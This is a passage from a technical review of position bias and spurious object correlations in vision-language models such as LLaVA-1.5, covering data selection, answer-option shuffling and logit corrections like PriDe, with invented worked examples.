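This places much of the failure in the language model, but doesn't show how it got there. Visual instruction tuning changes Vicuna's weights, so a bias learned from instruction data would be stored in the same part of the network as one learned earlier from text. The repair doesn't show the bias's origin either, because balanced examples can remove a bias whether it came from unbalanced examples or from something else.

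Ma and colleagues did not test the base language models on written descriptions of the scenes, or compare models before and after instruction tuning. If Vicuna also chose "behind" after reading that a sphere is to the left of a cube, the preference would probably predate LLaVA. If it didn't, possible causes would include the instruction data and the difficulty of combining image vectors with a text model.

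### How to separate the sources

Retraining LLaVA-1.5 on versions of A-OKVQA with balanced and skewed answer letters would show whether the skew contributes to position bias. To separate its effect from the other sources, the researcher would have to start every run from the same base model and encoder and measure the bias before and after tuning. The natural starting point is the end of LLaVA's first training stage, when the projector has been trained but Vicuna's weights are unchanged.

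If $b_0$ is the bias before tuning, the bias after tuning on skewed data is

$$b_{\text{skewed}} = b_0 + (b_{\text{balanced}}-b_0) + (b_{\text{skewed}}-b_{\text{balanced}})$$

The first term covers all the bias the model had before instruction tuning, the second covers the effect of tuning on balanced data, and the third covers the effect of skew in the answer key. Only the third would support the claim that models learn letter bias from an uneven answer key.

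The table gives invented results for the probability a model assigns to "A" on questions that provide no useful evidence. An unbiased model would assign it 25 percent. In the skewed versions, one letter is correct 40 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent.

| Source of the preference | Before tuning | Balanced data | "A" correct most often | "D" correct most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
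| Base model only | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Instruction data only | 25% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Tuning itself, with any letter frequencies | 25% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Base model, partly overwritten by the data | 35% | 28% | 38% | 23% |

Before tuning, the model is likely to be worse at using pictures, so the same letter preference would affect more of its answers on ordinary questions. Tuning would then seem to reduce the bias even if the preference stayed the same. Questions without useful evidence help avoid this error. The researcher should also read the probabilities of the letters directly, since a model that hasn't been tuned may not answer with a letter.

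In a test of object correlations, the two kinds of instruction data would differ in how often tables appear with people. Before tuning, a classifier on the encoder's output could measure how much the encoder relies on the presence of people to detect tables. Giving Vicuna a written list of the other objects in a scene, without the picture, could measure how strongly it predicts a table. Replacing the encoder with one trained on different data, while keeping the instruction data fixed, would then show how much of the finished model's reliance on people comes from the encoder. Xing and colleagues' reversed numbering could serve the same purpose for preferences about position in the image.

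Models trained on the same data can prefer different letters, so the letter experiment would need more than one run on each version of the data. With two base models, three versions and three random seeds, it would take eighteen runs.

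## Reducing bias by choosing and changing the training data

A developer can try to reduce these biases by choosing which examples to train on or by changing the examples. This can work even when the source of a bias is unknown. For instance, training on Ma and colleagues' balanced examples corrected much of a fault in the language model but did not show how the fault arose.

### Choosing examples similar to a model's failures

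ARDS is the selection method that Yang and colleagues propose against position bias and spurious correlations. It has four steps:

1. Perturb the questions and images of some evaluation examples in ways that suit the task. This might mean reordering the options of a multiple-choice question or changing the background of a picture.
2. Find the subgroups on which the model does worst.
3. Represent these subgroups and the candidate training examples as vectors in one space, where examples with similar images and text lie close together.
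4. Build the training set mainly from the candidates closest to the worst subgroups.

*Does the Question Really Matter?* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as using weighted sampling, so a more distant candidate is less likely to enter the training set but isn't necessarily excluded.

Yang and colleagues report that ARDS makes models substantially more robust and uses data more efficiently. It needs no data from the downstream tasks and no compute-intensive gradient calculations, and training sets chosen with a smaller model also work for larger ones.

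ARDS could weaken a spurious correlation. If the model does worst on dining tables without people, the closest training pictures should include other tables without people, which are bias-conflicting examples. The link to position bias is less direct. If the model does worst when the correct answer is "D", the training questions closest in meaning will cover similar topics, but their correct answers can be any letter. ARDS could still help, because letter preferences mostly determine the model's answer when it has little evidence, and more training on those topics would give it more. Comparing the selected data with a random subset that has the same letter counts would show how much of the improvement comes from the topics.

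### Why ordinary selection keeps or worsens bias

Most selection methods try to preserve a model's average performance with less data. COINCIDE, the method in *Concept-skill Transferability-based Data Selection*, groups examples by a small model's internal activations. It then samples from each group according to how dense the group is and how well its skills transfer to other groups. *CoIDO* (2025) optimises the importance and diversity of examples together. Neither method is designed to distinguish an image of a table with people from one of an empty table, though either might do so by chance.

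Researchers usually score a subset of the training data by dividing the model's result on each benchmark after training on the subset by its result after training on the full data, then averaging these ratios. Preserving a shortcut doesn't lower a subset's score if the shortcut also works on the benchmarks.

Selection can also make a skew worse. *ViCoR* (2026) compared subsets containing 20 percent of a medical instruction dataset. In the full dataset, the concentration on the most common clinical label was 0.36, and random selection left it at 0.35. The gradient-based methods GraNd and LESS raised it to 0.59 and 0.58, and both lost a quarter of the rare labels. This may be because examples with the same short answer push the model's output in the same direction. LESS, which looks for gradients similar to those of a few target examples, would then favour the targets' most common answers.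 These figures describe the data before any training, and the labels are medical findings rather than option letters.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, followed the effect through to the trained models. They used ten image and text classification datasets with known spurious features. For a class $y$ and a spurious feature $a$, they measure the association as

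$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

and call the largest value in a dataset its bias level. In the invented audit of 100 pictures, people appear in 60 of the 70 pictures with tables and in 70 pictures overall, so $B$ is 1.22 for tables and people. For pictures with neither, it is (20/30)/(30/100), or 2.22, which is the bias level.

One of their selection scores, EL2N, measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer, so harder examples score higher. On a version of UrbanCars in which an accompanying object is the misleading cue, a random tenth of the data had a bias level of 1.92, compared with 1.54 for the hardest tenth and 2.0 for the easiest. With two equally large and equally skewed classes, 2.0 means that no bias-conflicting examples remain.

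Some scores measure how unusual an example's vector is. These scores are less closely tied to the bias, so Dharmasiri and colleagues consider them safer, but the evidence is mixed. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95 percent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land, subsets chosen with one such score had bias levels from 1.89 to 2.00, compared with 1.87 for a random subset. By the same arithmetic, the share of bias-conflicting examples was 6.5 percent in the random subset and as low as zero in the chosen subsets.

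### Less biased data and more robust models

A lower bias level did not reliably produce a more robust model. These are worst-group accuracies from five of the ten datasets after training on 40 percent of the data:

| Dataset | Random | Groups balanced | Hardest examples | Easiest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| UrbanCars, accompanying objects | 52.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 49.6% |
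| CelebA hair colour | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

Choosing the hardest examples worked better than random selection on six of the ten datasets, equally well on one and worse on three. Balancing the groups requires labels for the spurious feature, and it still did worse than random selection on three datasets.

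Training on the hardest examples worked especially badly when the subsets were very small. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group and varied only their difficulty. Choosing the hardest examples within each group made models about as robust as choosing at random, or less so. Hard examples include mislabelled and very unusual pictures, which teach a model little about the class. Leaving out the hardest 3 percent improved robustness for some of the smallest subsets.

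Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, also separate the mix of groups from the choice of examples within them. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's vector into many features that are mostly zero. Each feature tends to respond to one visual pattern, such as a beak or a hand. If $x_i[c]$ is the strength of pattern $c$ in image $i$, the basic version chooses a subset $S$ that maximises

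$$F(S) = \sum_c \log\left(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\right)$$

The logarithm favours rare patterns. Raising a pattern's total from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the score, while raising it from 99 to 100 adds only 0.01. The full method also credits an image for patterns in similar images, so that it doesn't fill the subset with outliers.

Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on a subset containing a tenth of Waterbirds. They also built three comparison subsets that matched this one in the number of pictures of each type of bird on each background. The last column gives the share of birds that the model classified correctly on all four replacement backgrounds.

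| Subset | Bias-conflicting examples | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |
| Same groups, random pictures | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Same groups, easy pictures | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Same groups, hard pictures | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |

Matching the groups accounts for 11.4 of the 16.3 points gained in worst-group accuracy and 26.6 of the 28.9 points gained on replaced backgrounds. The choice of pictures within each group still matters, since hard pictures cancelled the whole gain in worst-group accuracy from a better mix.

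Training on all the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.1 percent, well above the result for any of these subsets. About 5 percent of the full dataset is bias-conflicting, so it contains more than twice as many bias-conflicting pictures as Zhang and colleagues' subset. Their method was also not the best on Spawrious, another dataset with misleading backgrounds.

Both studies used classifiers with a fixed set of classes. An instruction dataset has no group labels and mixes yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, and long descriptions, so the effects may be larger or smaller in LLaVA.

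### Choosing examples that need the image

Three methods from 2026 try to remove questions that a model can answer without looking. Two of them compare the loss on the correct answer with and without visual information. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Selective Training for Large Vision Language Models via Visual Information Gain*, blur the image:

$$\text{VIG} = \mathcal{L}(A \mid Q, I_{\text{blurred}}) - \mathcal{L}(A \mid Q, I)$$

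Here $Q$ is the question, $I$ the image, $A$ the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ the average loss per answer token. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, instead block the language model's access to the image vectors:

$$\text{VisNec} = \mathcal{L}(A \mid Q) - \mathcal{L}(A \mid Q, I)$$

The third method, CVS, comes from Sun and colleagues and removes the question instead of the image. A separate model judges whether the answer is valid, and its probabilities of saying "yes" and "no" give two scores:

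$$\text{CVS}_{\text{yes}} = \log\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid I,Q,A)}{P(\text{yes} \mid I,A)}, \qquad \text{CVS}_{\text{no}} = \log\frac{P(\text{no} \mid I,Q,A)}{P(\text{no} \mid I,A)}$$

CVS keeps an example if adding the question makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. Among those, it prioritizes examples with the lowest positive $\text{CVS}_{\text{yes}}$. Sun and colleagues argue that a large increase in the likelihood of "yes" means the question and answer fit together too easily.

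Lee and Hwang give an example from LLaVA-1.5's data that common sense can answer. It asks what the trail behind a boat is called and offers flood, eruption, draft and wake. The table compares it with the question about the cake on the dinner table, using invented probabilities and assuming that a blurred image is as uninformative as a missing one:

| | Boat's wake | Cake on the table |
|---|---|---|
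| Correct answer, with image | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Correct answer, without image | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| **VIG and VisNec** | **0.05** | **1.16** |
| Judge accepts answer, with question | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Judge accepts answer, without question | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| **CVS (yes)** | **0.11** | **0.41** |

VIG and VisNec both rank the cake question higher. With these numbers, CVS ranks the boat question higher, because the judge already rates "wake" as a valid answer when given only the picture. CVS never tests whether someone could answer without the picture, so it may keep questions that the other two methods would remove.

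The methods also use the scores differently. Lee and Hwang keep the 70 percent of image examples with the highest VIG and, within these, compute the loss only on tokens whose gain passes the same threshold. In LLaVA-1.5's data, the gain is 3.59 for the word "white" and 0.03 for "a". Dong and colleagues discard every example with a score of zero or less, group the questions by meaning into 20 clusters, and keep the highest-scoring examples from each cluster so that no single task dominates.

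### When the score misjudges an example

A low VIG score can mean either that a question can be answered without the image or that the scoring model fails to use the image. Lee and Hwang computed VIG with LLaVA-1.5 after its first training stage and found that scores for POPE questions centred near zero. Half of POPE's correct answers are "no", so the wording alone is little help in answering them. The scores were probably low because the model was still poor at answering such questions from pictures.

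Negative scores are meant to identify wrong labels. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the stated answer to "Is it outdoors?" is "yes" although the picture shows a furnished room, and the example scores −1.21. A correctly labelled bias-conflicting example can also get a negative score. Suppose the scoring model answers "Is there a dining table in the image?" by looking only for people, and has learned the frequencies in the invented audit:

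| Picture | Number | Correct answer's probability without image | With image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table and people | 60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Table, no people | 10 | 0.70 | 0.33 | −0.74 |
| People, no table | 10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.74 |
| Neither | 20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

VisNec would discard all 20 bias-conflicting pictures, and the presence of people would then predict tables perfectly. In this case the score is the logarithm of Dharmasiri and colleagues' $B$, so the filter removes exactly the groups in which the cue gives the wrong prediction. A real scoring model also responds to the tables themselves, so the filter would keep some of these pictures. Counting the pictures in each of the four groups before and after filtering would show how many it removes.

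Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a model never encounters missing images in training, which could distort the scores. They argue that this doesn't matter because they rank examples within clusters instead of using a fixed threshold. However, their first step does use a fixed threshold, discarding every example that scores zero or below.

A scoring model's preference for certain letters also affects the scores. Suppose that without the image, the model gives "A" a probability of 35 percent and each other letter about 22 percent, and that the image favours the correct option by 50 to 1. The score is then 1.01 when "A" is correct and 1.46 when "D" is. Selecting the examples with the highest scores would leave too few "A" answers, which might offset the model's preference or replace it with another one. Shuffling the options again after selection would avoid the problem.

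*DICS* (2026) applies a related criterion to a collection of six million examples, namely whether the image, instruction and response are consistent with one another. This could remove descriptions of forks that aren't there, but it would not remove a spurious correlation, because "yes" is consistent with a picture of people around a table.

### Results on bias tests and on averages

Of the three methods, VIG has the most direct evidence of reduced bias. Lee and Hwang trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without it:

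| Test | Full data | VIG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a misleading caption | 32.1% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy without one | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Captions with an absent object (CHAIR) | 52.9% | 47.0% |
| Answers with hallucinations (MMHal) | 71.3% | 62.8% |
| POPE accuracy | 85.9% | 85.9% |

In the caption test, the model received the correct picture with text suggesting a wrong answer. Its accuracy on this test rose by ten points but barely changed on ordinary questions, which suggests that it relied more on the picture when the two disagreed. It still got most of the caption test questions wrong. A model can also improve its CHAIR score simply by mentioning fewer objects, and the 7B model's unchanged POPE score is no evidence that it got better at recognising absent ones. The 13B model's POPE accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

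Lee and Hwang also tested selecting examples without the token filter. They write that this beat full-data training on all four benchmarks they compared, but in their results it did so only on the two hallucination tests. The model scored 57.6 on MMBench, compared with 65.5 after full-data training, and 58.1 on open-ended questions, compared with 59.0. Adding the token filter raised its scores to 66.3 on MMBench and 61.2 on open-ended questions. Selecting examples therefore reduced hallucination somewhat, but improving on the other two benchmarks also required the token filter.

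VisNec's main results are averages. Dong and colleagues reached 100.2 percent of full-data performance over ten benchmarks by training on 15 percent of LLaVA-1.5's mixture. They reached 115.8 percent with 15 percent of Vision-Flan, a collection of 186,000 examples from nearly 200 tasks. POPE is one of the ten benchmarks but has no special weight in the average.

Sun and colleagues report that training on a tenth of Vision-Flan selected by CVS gives 103.5 percent of full-data performance, compared with 95.3 percent for a random tenth. Two benchmarks of text in documents and infographics account for much of the CVS result. Full-data training scored about 16 percent on each, so gains of five or six points count as relative improvements of 34 and 40 percent. Without these two benchmarks, the average falls to 97.4 percent for CVS and 92.1 percent for random selection.

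None of their benchmarks specifically tests for bias. The closest is MMStar, whose questions require the image. The score rose from 35.3 to 37.7 on MMStar but fell from 47.3 to 39.5 on GQA, which tests reasoning about photographs and has balanced answers. On a tenth of another dataset, The Cauldron, CVS did no better overall than random selection.

### Changing the examples

Selection can only remove examples, so to balance the 100 invented pictures, a developer would have to cut every group to ten and discard 60 pictures. Adding or editing examples avoids this loss.

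The simplest edit is to reorder the answer options. Rotating them makes each letter the correct answer equally often but keeps the options in the same circular sequence. Shuffling them at random also varies which wrong options are next to each other, and it balances the letters closely enough in large datasets. With A-OKVQA's 17,100 questions, each letter's share of correct answers would typically differ from 25 percent by about 0.3 percentage points, or by about 0.9 in a subset with 15 percent of the questions.

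When the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, a model gains nothing in training by preferring one letter, but an existing preference fades only slowly. If a model with no evidence for any answer gives "A" a probability of 35 percent and splits the rest equally among the other three letters, correcting this lowers its average loss on such questions by only 0.02. That may be why training on shuffled copies reduced the bias of Xue and colleagues' text model without eliminating it.

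Training the model to answer "C. a cake" instead of "C" teaches it to connect the letter with its content. Xue and colleagues' mixed results suggest that this isn't enough by itself. Leaving out the letter has a different drawback, because how often each answer, such as "2" or "white", appears in the data then directly affects the loss.

The number of options in the training examples also matters. Text models trained on two options favoured "A" and "B" in longer lists. Training on the five-candidate lists in *Making Large Vision Language Models to be Good Few-shot Learners* produced no such preference. Varying the list length during training would be a sensible precaution.

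The early remedy for models' habit of saying "yes" was the negative instructions in LRV-Instruction, a 2023 dataset by Liu and colleagues. The dataset covers 16 kinds of task with open-ended answers, so a model also has to correct false assumptions in its own words. Later researchers generated wrong answers automatically, by hiding the image or the text from a model, and trained models to prefer the correct answer. Some of the generated answers are right, so training needs to give doubtful pairs less weight.

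Negative instructions can weaken an object correlation only if they ask about absent objects that often appear with what is in the image. Asking about a dining table when people are sitting on a lawn teaches a model that people can appear without a table, whereas asking about a giraffe at a family dinner only teaches it to say "no" sometimes.

| Method | Bias it can reduce | Bias it can leave |
|---|---|---|
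| Shuffling options | Letter and position preferences | Longer correct options, language priors, object correlations |
| Answering with letter and content | Weak links between letters and options | Common answers, object correlations |
| Negative instructions | Assuming that whatever the question mentions is present | Correlations with objects the instructions never mention |
| VIG and VisNec | Language priors | Visual shortcuts, which also make the image seem useful |
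| Balancing groups | The labelled correlation | Every unlabelled correlation |
| ARDS | Failures that its perturbations reveal | Failures that they don't reveal |

### Cues nobody has named

Shuffling the answer options reduces position bias even if the developer doesn't know which letter the model prefers. Correcting a spurious correlation with an object is harder, because the developer usually has to identify the object first.

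One way to find bias-conflicting examples without labels is to look for examples that are hard to learn. Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked Waterbirds pictures by how often a model learned and then forgot them. This ranking found bias-conflicting pictures with an average precision of 23.9 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for a random order. On MetaShift, which has more realistic backgrounds, the ranking was little better than chance, with an average precision of 35.9 percent compared with 30.4 percent.

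Sparse autoencoders can find visual patterns before anyone knows whether they matter. In a dataset of North American birds, Zhang and colleagues found that one such pattern, hands, occurred in 160 of 23,929 training pictures. A random tenth of the data included 20 of these pictures, covering 20 kinds of bird, while the subset chosen by their method included 60, covering 50 kinds. Accuracy on test pictures with prominent hands was 51.4 percent after training on their subset and 28.6 percent after training on the random one. Both percentages would be consistent with a test group of only 35 pictures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

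*Escaping the SpuriVerse* suggests that training on known cues may help with unknown ones, but its fine-tuned model also became less accurate on ordinary questions. A developer could instead check whether any pattern an autoencoder finds in LLaVA-1.5's mixture predicts the answer to a common type of question. Zhang and colleagues' bird subset contained 8,951 patterns. Testing that many at the 1 percent significance level would produce about 90 false alarms for each type of question, so the developer would have to check each suspected cue on new pictures before changing the data.

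## Correcting a trained model

Changing the training data helps only those who can retrain the model. Others can still combine a trained model's answers differently, adjust its logits or make small changes to its weights. Researchers developed most of these corrections on text-only models.

### Averaging over reordered options

The simplest correction for option bias is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and combine the results. Counting which option the model chooses most often can produce a tie. If the model answers "A" to all four rotations of the dinner table question, then the vase, the laptop, the cake and the cat each get one vote. Averaging the probabilities for each option can break this tie, because the cake may have come a close second whenever it wasn't under "A".

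Four options have 24 orderings and five have 120. Zheng and colleagues, who measured letter preferences in twenty text models, therefore also tested a cheaper version that uses only the rotations:

$$P_{\text{avg}}(o) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} P\left(d_r(o) \mid r\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $d_r(o)$ is the letter next to option $o$ in rotation $r$. Each option appears under each letter once, so each benefits once from a favoured letter. On MMLU, this method raised accuracy by an average of 4.9 points across the twenty models, but it takes four model runs per question instead of one. In a LLaVA-style model, the image vectors come before the question, so the runs could share that part of the computation.

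Like MMBench's circular evaluation, this version misses changes that come from rearranging only the wrong options.

### Estimating a letter preference and dividing it out

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, avoids most of this cost by measuring the preference on a few questions. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two factors, the model's prior preference for the letter and its belief about the option beside it:

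$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q, I) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q)\; P_{\text{content}}(o_{I(i)} \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d_i$ is the $i$-th letter, and $o_{I(i)}$ is the option that ordering $I$ puts beside it. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a small share of the test questions at random, such as 5 percent, and ask each one in all its rotations.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has been beside every letter once, so the contents add the same amount to each letter's average, and any differences come from the prior.
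3. Turn these averages into probabilities that sum to one, which gives the prior for that question. Then average the priors over the sampled questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the largest result.

A question with two options shows how swapping them cancels the effect of their contents. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 86 percent when option A is the cake and option B is the vase, and 40 percent when the two are swapped. The odds of "A" are then 6 to 1 and 2 to 3. The product of these odds is 4, and its square root is 2, so the prior odds of "A" are 2 to 1, or 67 to 33 percent. If the model then gives "A" 60 percent and "B" 40 percent on a new question, dividing by the prior gives 0.9 for "A" and 1.2 for "B", so the corrected answer is "B".

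PriDe doesn't need the correct answers. When 5 percent of the questions are run with the options in four rotations and the rest are run once, it takes an average of 1.15 model runs per question. It also doesn't need to separate letter bias from position bias, because the prior includes both as long as "A" is always at the top.

The two Vicuna models that LLaVA-1.5 is built on had these results on MMLU. The spread is again the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters of the correct answers.

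| Correction | Runs per question | 7B spread | 7B accuracy | 13B spread | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10.9 points | 48.7% | 8.2 points | 54.4% |
| Average over rotations | 4 | 5.2 points | 51.0% | 4.8 points | 56.6% |
| PriDe, using 5% of questions | 1.15 | 5.2 points | 49.1% | 2.5 points | 55.2% |

PriDe reduced the spread at least as much as full averaging, but it raised accuracy less. The spread that remains after averaging must come from differences between the questions whose correct answers were originally A, B, C and D. It can't come from a letter preference, because the averaged answer is the same whichever rotation comes first. So the 13B model's lower spread with PriDe isn't evidence that PriDe removed more letter bias than averaging did.

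PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's top two choices. A prior estimated on one subject also worked on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

### Correcting the logits of multimodal models

Atabuzzaman and colleagues designed a similar correction for multimodal models. They estimate the preference in two ways:

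$$B_{\text{gen}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{softmax}\left(f_\theta(Q_i)\right), \qquad B_{\text{ctx}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{softmax}\left(f_\theta(Q_j)\right)$$

$f_\theta(Q)$ holds the model's logits for the four letters, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The $n$ questions behind $B_{\text{gen}}$ are templates without meaningful content. The $m$ questions behind $B_{\text{ctx}}$ are a random tenth of the real ones. They subtract each vector's mean, so that its entries sum to zero, and average the two vectors to get the bias vector $B$. The corrected logits are

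$$L' = L - \alpha_{\text{adp}}B, \qquad \alpha_{\text{adp}} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\exp(\text{conf}-\tau)}, \qquad \text{conf} = \max(L)-\text{mean}(L)$$

By default, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 2. The scaling factor $\alpha_{\text{adp}}$ shrinks as confidence grows, so the correction mainly affects uncertain answers. Here are two invented examples:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias vector | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
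| Uncertain answer, logits | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Uncertain answer, corrected | 1.84 | 1.94 | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| Confident answer, logits | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Confident answer, corrected | 4.95 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The uncertain answer has a confidence of 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 and a scaling factor of about 0.80, and the choice changes from A to B. The confident answer has a confidence of 3 and a scaling factor of about 0.27, and the choice stays the same.

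This correction is much weaker than dividing out a prior. The bias vector in the table corresponds to average probabilities of 45, 20, 20 and 15 percent. Dividing by these would lower A's logit relative to B's by ln(0.45/0.20), or 0.81, while the method lowers it by 0.20 for the uncertain answer. With the default settings, the method cannot change the difference between two logits by more than 0.88.

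Even so, it raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy by up to 21.3 points. The largest gain, from 45.0 to 66.3 percent, was on medium-difficulty dog questions that name the breeds. If this result used the default settings, the correct option's logit must have been within 0.88 of the highest on at least a fifth of those questions. LLaVA gained an average of 8.5 points on medium questions and 3.1 on hard ones, although its preference for "A" was most visible on the hard ones. On hard questions, the model may have had too little evidence to find the right answer even without the preference.

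Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost slightly in two of the reported settings and gained less than two points in the rest. Atabuzzaman and colleagues write that the method helps most when the options don't name the species or model, but LLaVA gained an average of 7.8 points with names and 3.9 without. They also had a language model rewrite some of the bird and dog questions in a more natural style, and LLaVA gained 1.2 to 5.0 points on these.

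The method's result depends on which real questions are sampled, because $B_{\text{ctx}}$ reflects the correct answers as well as the model's preferences. Suppose an unbiased model answers every question correctly and with certainty, and "A" is correct for 40 percent of the sample. Its entry for "A" in $B_{\text{ctx}}$ would be 0.15, so the correction would push the model away from "A" even when "A" is correct. Correct answers in this benchmark are spread nearly evenly across the letters, which limits the problem. But a tenth of the 600 dog questions at one difficulty level is 60 questions, and in a sample that small each letter's share would typically be off by five or six percentage points. PriDe avoids this by rotating the answer options in its sample questions.

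The reported gains are in accuracy with the options in their usual order. They don't measure how often the corrected answers would still change if the options were reordered.

### Skewed answers and changed answers

*One Bias Score, Two Factors*, from October 2026, explains why a correction can make a model's letter choices more even without making its answers much more stable. Suppose a researcher asks every question in all its rotations. If a model always chooses the same content, that content appears once under each letter, so the question adds equally to all the letter counts. Only questions with changing answers can make the counts uneven. It follows that

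$$\text{SD of letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes at least once. The skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions. Two invented models show how different behaviour can give the same overall result:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 60% | 20% |
| Choices of A, B, C, D when answers change | 35%, 25%, 20%, 20% | 55%, 25%, 10%, 10% |
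| Skew | 0.061 | 0.184 |
| Choices of A, B, C, D on all questions | 31%, 25%, 22%, 22% | 31%, 25%, 22%, 22% |

The study tested 41 text models on 12 benchmarks. It compared PriDe with a method that runs each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. The table shows the results for benchmarks with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric averages, and the accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters for the correct answer.

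| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy gap | Accuracy | Same wrong answer in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | About 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe and reversal narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts, but only reversal makes answers change less often. Reversal also leaves fewer cases in which reordering the options changes which of two models scores higher.

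One of the study's examples shows how a question can keep flipping after a correction. Phi-3-mini answered "A" in all four rotations of a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. When the correct answer, heat, was B or C, the model preferred "A" by 56 to 44 percent, and when heat was D, by 68 to 32. Dividing out a 1.5-to-1 preference for "A" over each other letter would correct the answers when heat was B or C, but not when it was D, because 68 to 32 is more than 2 to 1. The model would choose "A" less often, but the question would still count as flipped.

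If PriDe's assumptions held exactly and it used the correct prior for each question, its answers would not change with the order of the options. In practice, it applies one average prior to many questions. The study doesn't separate the effect of this averaging from other causes of the remaining order sensitivity, such as the order changing the probabilities the model assigns to the options' contents.

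Reversal pairs A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that falls steadily from A to D but not a preference for both A and D over B and C. It also lowers the flip rate partly by making the model repeat the same wrong answer in every rotation. The share of questions where this happened rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy.

### Reasoning before answering

Evidence from October 2026 suggests that models are less affected by the place of the correct answer if they reason first. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* moved every correct answer in MMLU to A, then to B, C and D, and compared the best and worst accuracies. The models answered either directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step":

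| Model | Gap when answering directly | Gap after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

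The gap shrank for six of the eight models. It stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and grew for DeepSeek-V3.2, which started with the smallest gap. When the prompt also contained five solved examples, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's gap from 2.2 to 8.1 points.

The study concludes that models with a built-in mode for long reasoning are nearly immune to position bias. Its evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models. In this mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across answer positions, while DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias and became slightly less accurate. Large gaps remained in other languages after step-by-step reasoning, including 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic.

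Reasoning helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, much less. Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced the spread across letters from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU and left it almost unchanged on ARC. Telling the model that the options had been shuffled and that it should treat them fairly made the spread slightly larger on both benchmarks.

Reasoning may help because the model works out the content of the answer before choosing a letter, or just because it provides more evidence, which reduces the influence of a letter preference. Reasoning wouldn't help much if the model missed the relevant detail in a photograph, so these text results may overstate the benefit for questions about images. It also makes the model produce many more tokens per answer, which can take more compute than averaging over four rotations.

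### Why these corrections don't work for visual cues

A model's preference for "A" is similar from question to question, so it can be estimated once and removed. But the effect of treating people as a sign of a dining table varies from picture to picture, pushing the answer towards "yes" in some and "no" in others.

In the invented audit of 100 pictures, the odds of a table were 6 to 1 with people, 1 to 2 without, and 7 to 3 overall. Suppose a model has learned these odds and decides whether there is a table only by checking for people. Dividing its odds of "yes" by the overall 7 to 3 changes them to about 2.6 to 1 with people and 1 to 4.7 without. The model still answers "yes" whenever there are people and "no" whenever there aren't. This correction could reduce a general habit of answering "yes", but the odds with people remain twelve times the odds without them.

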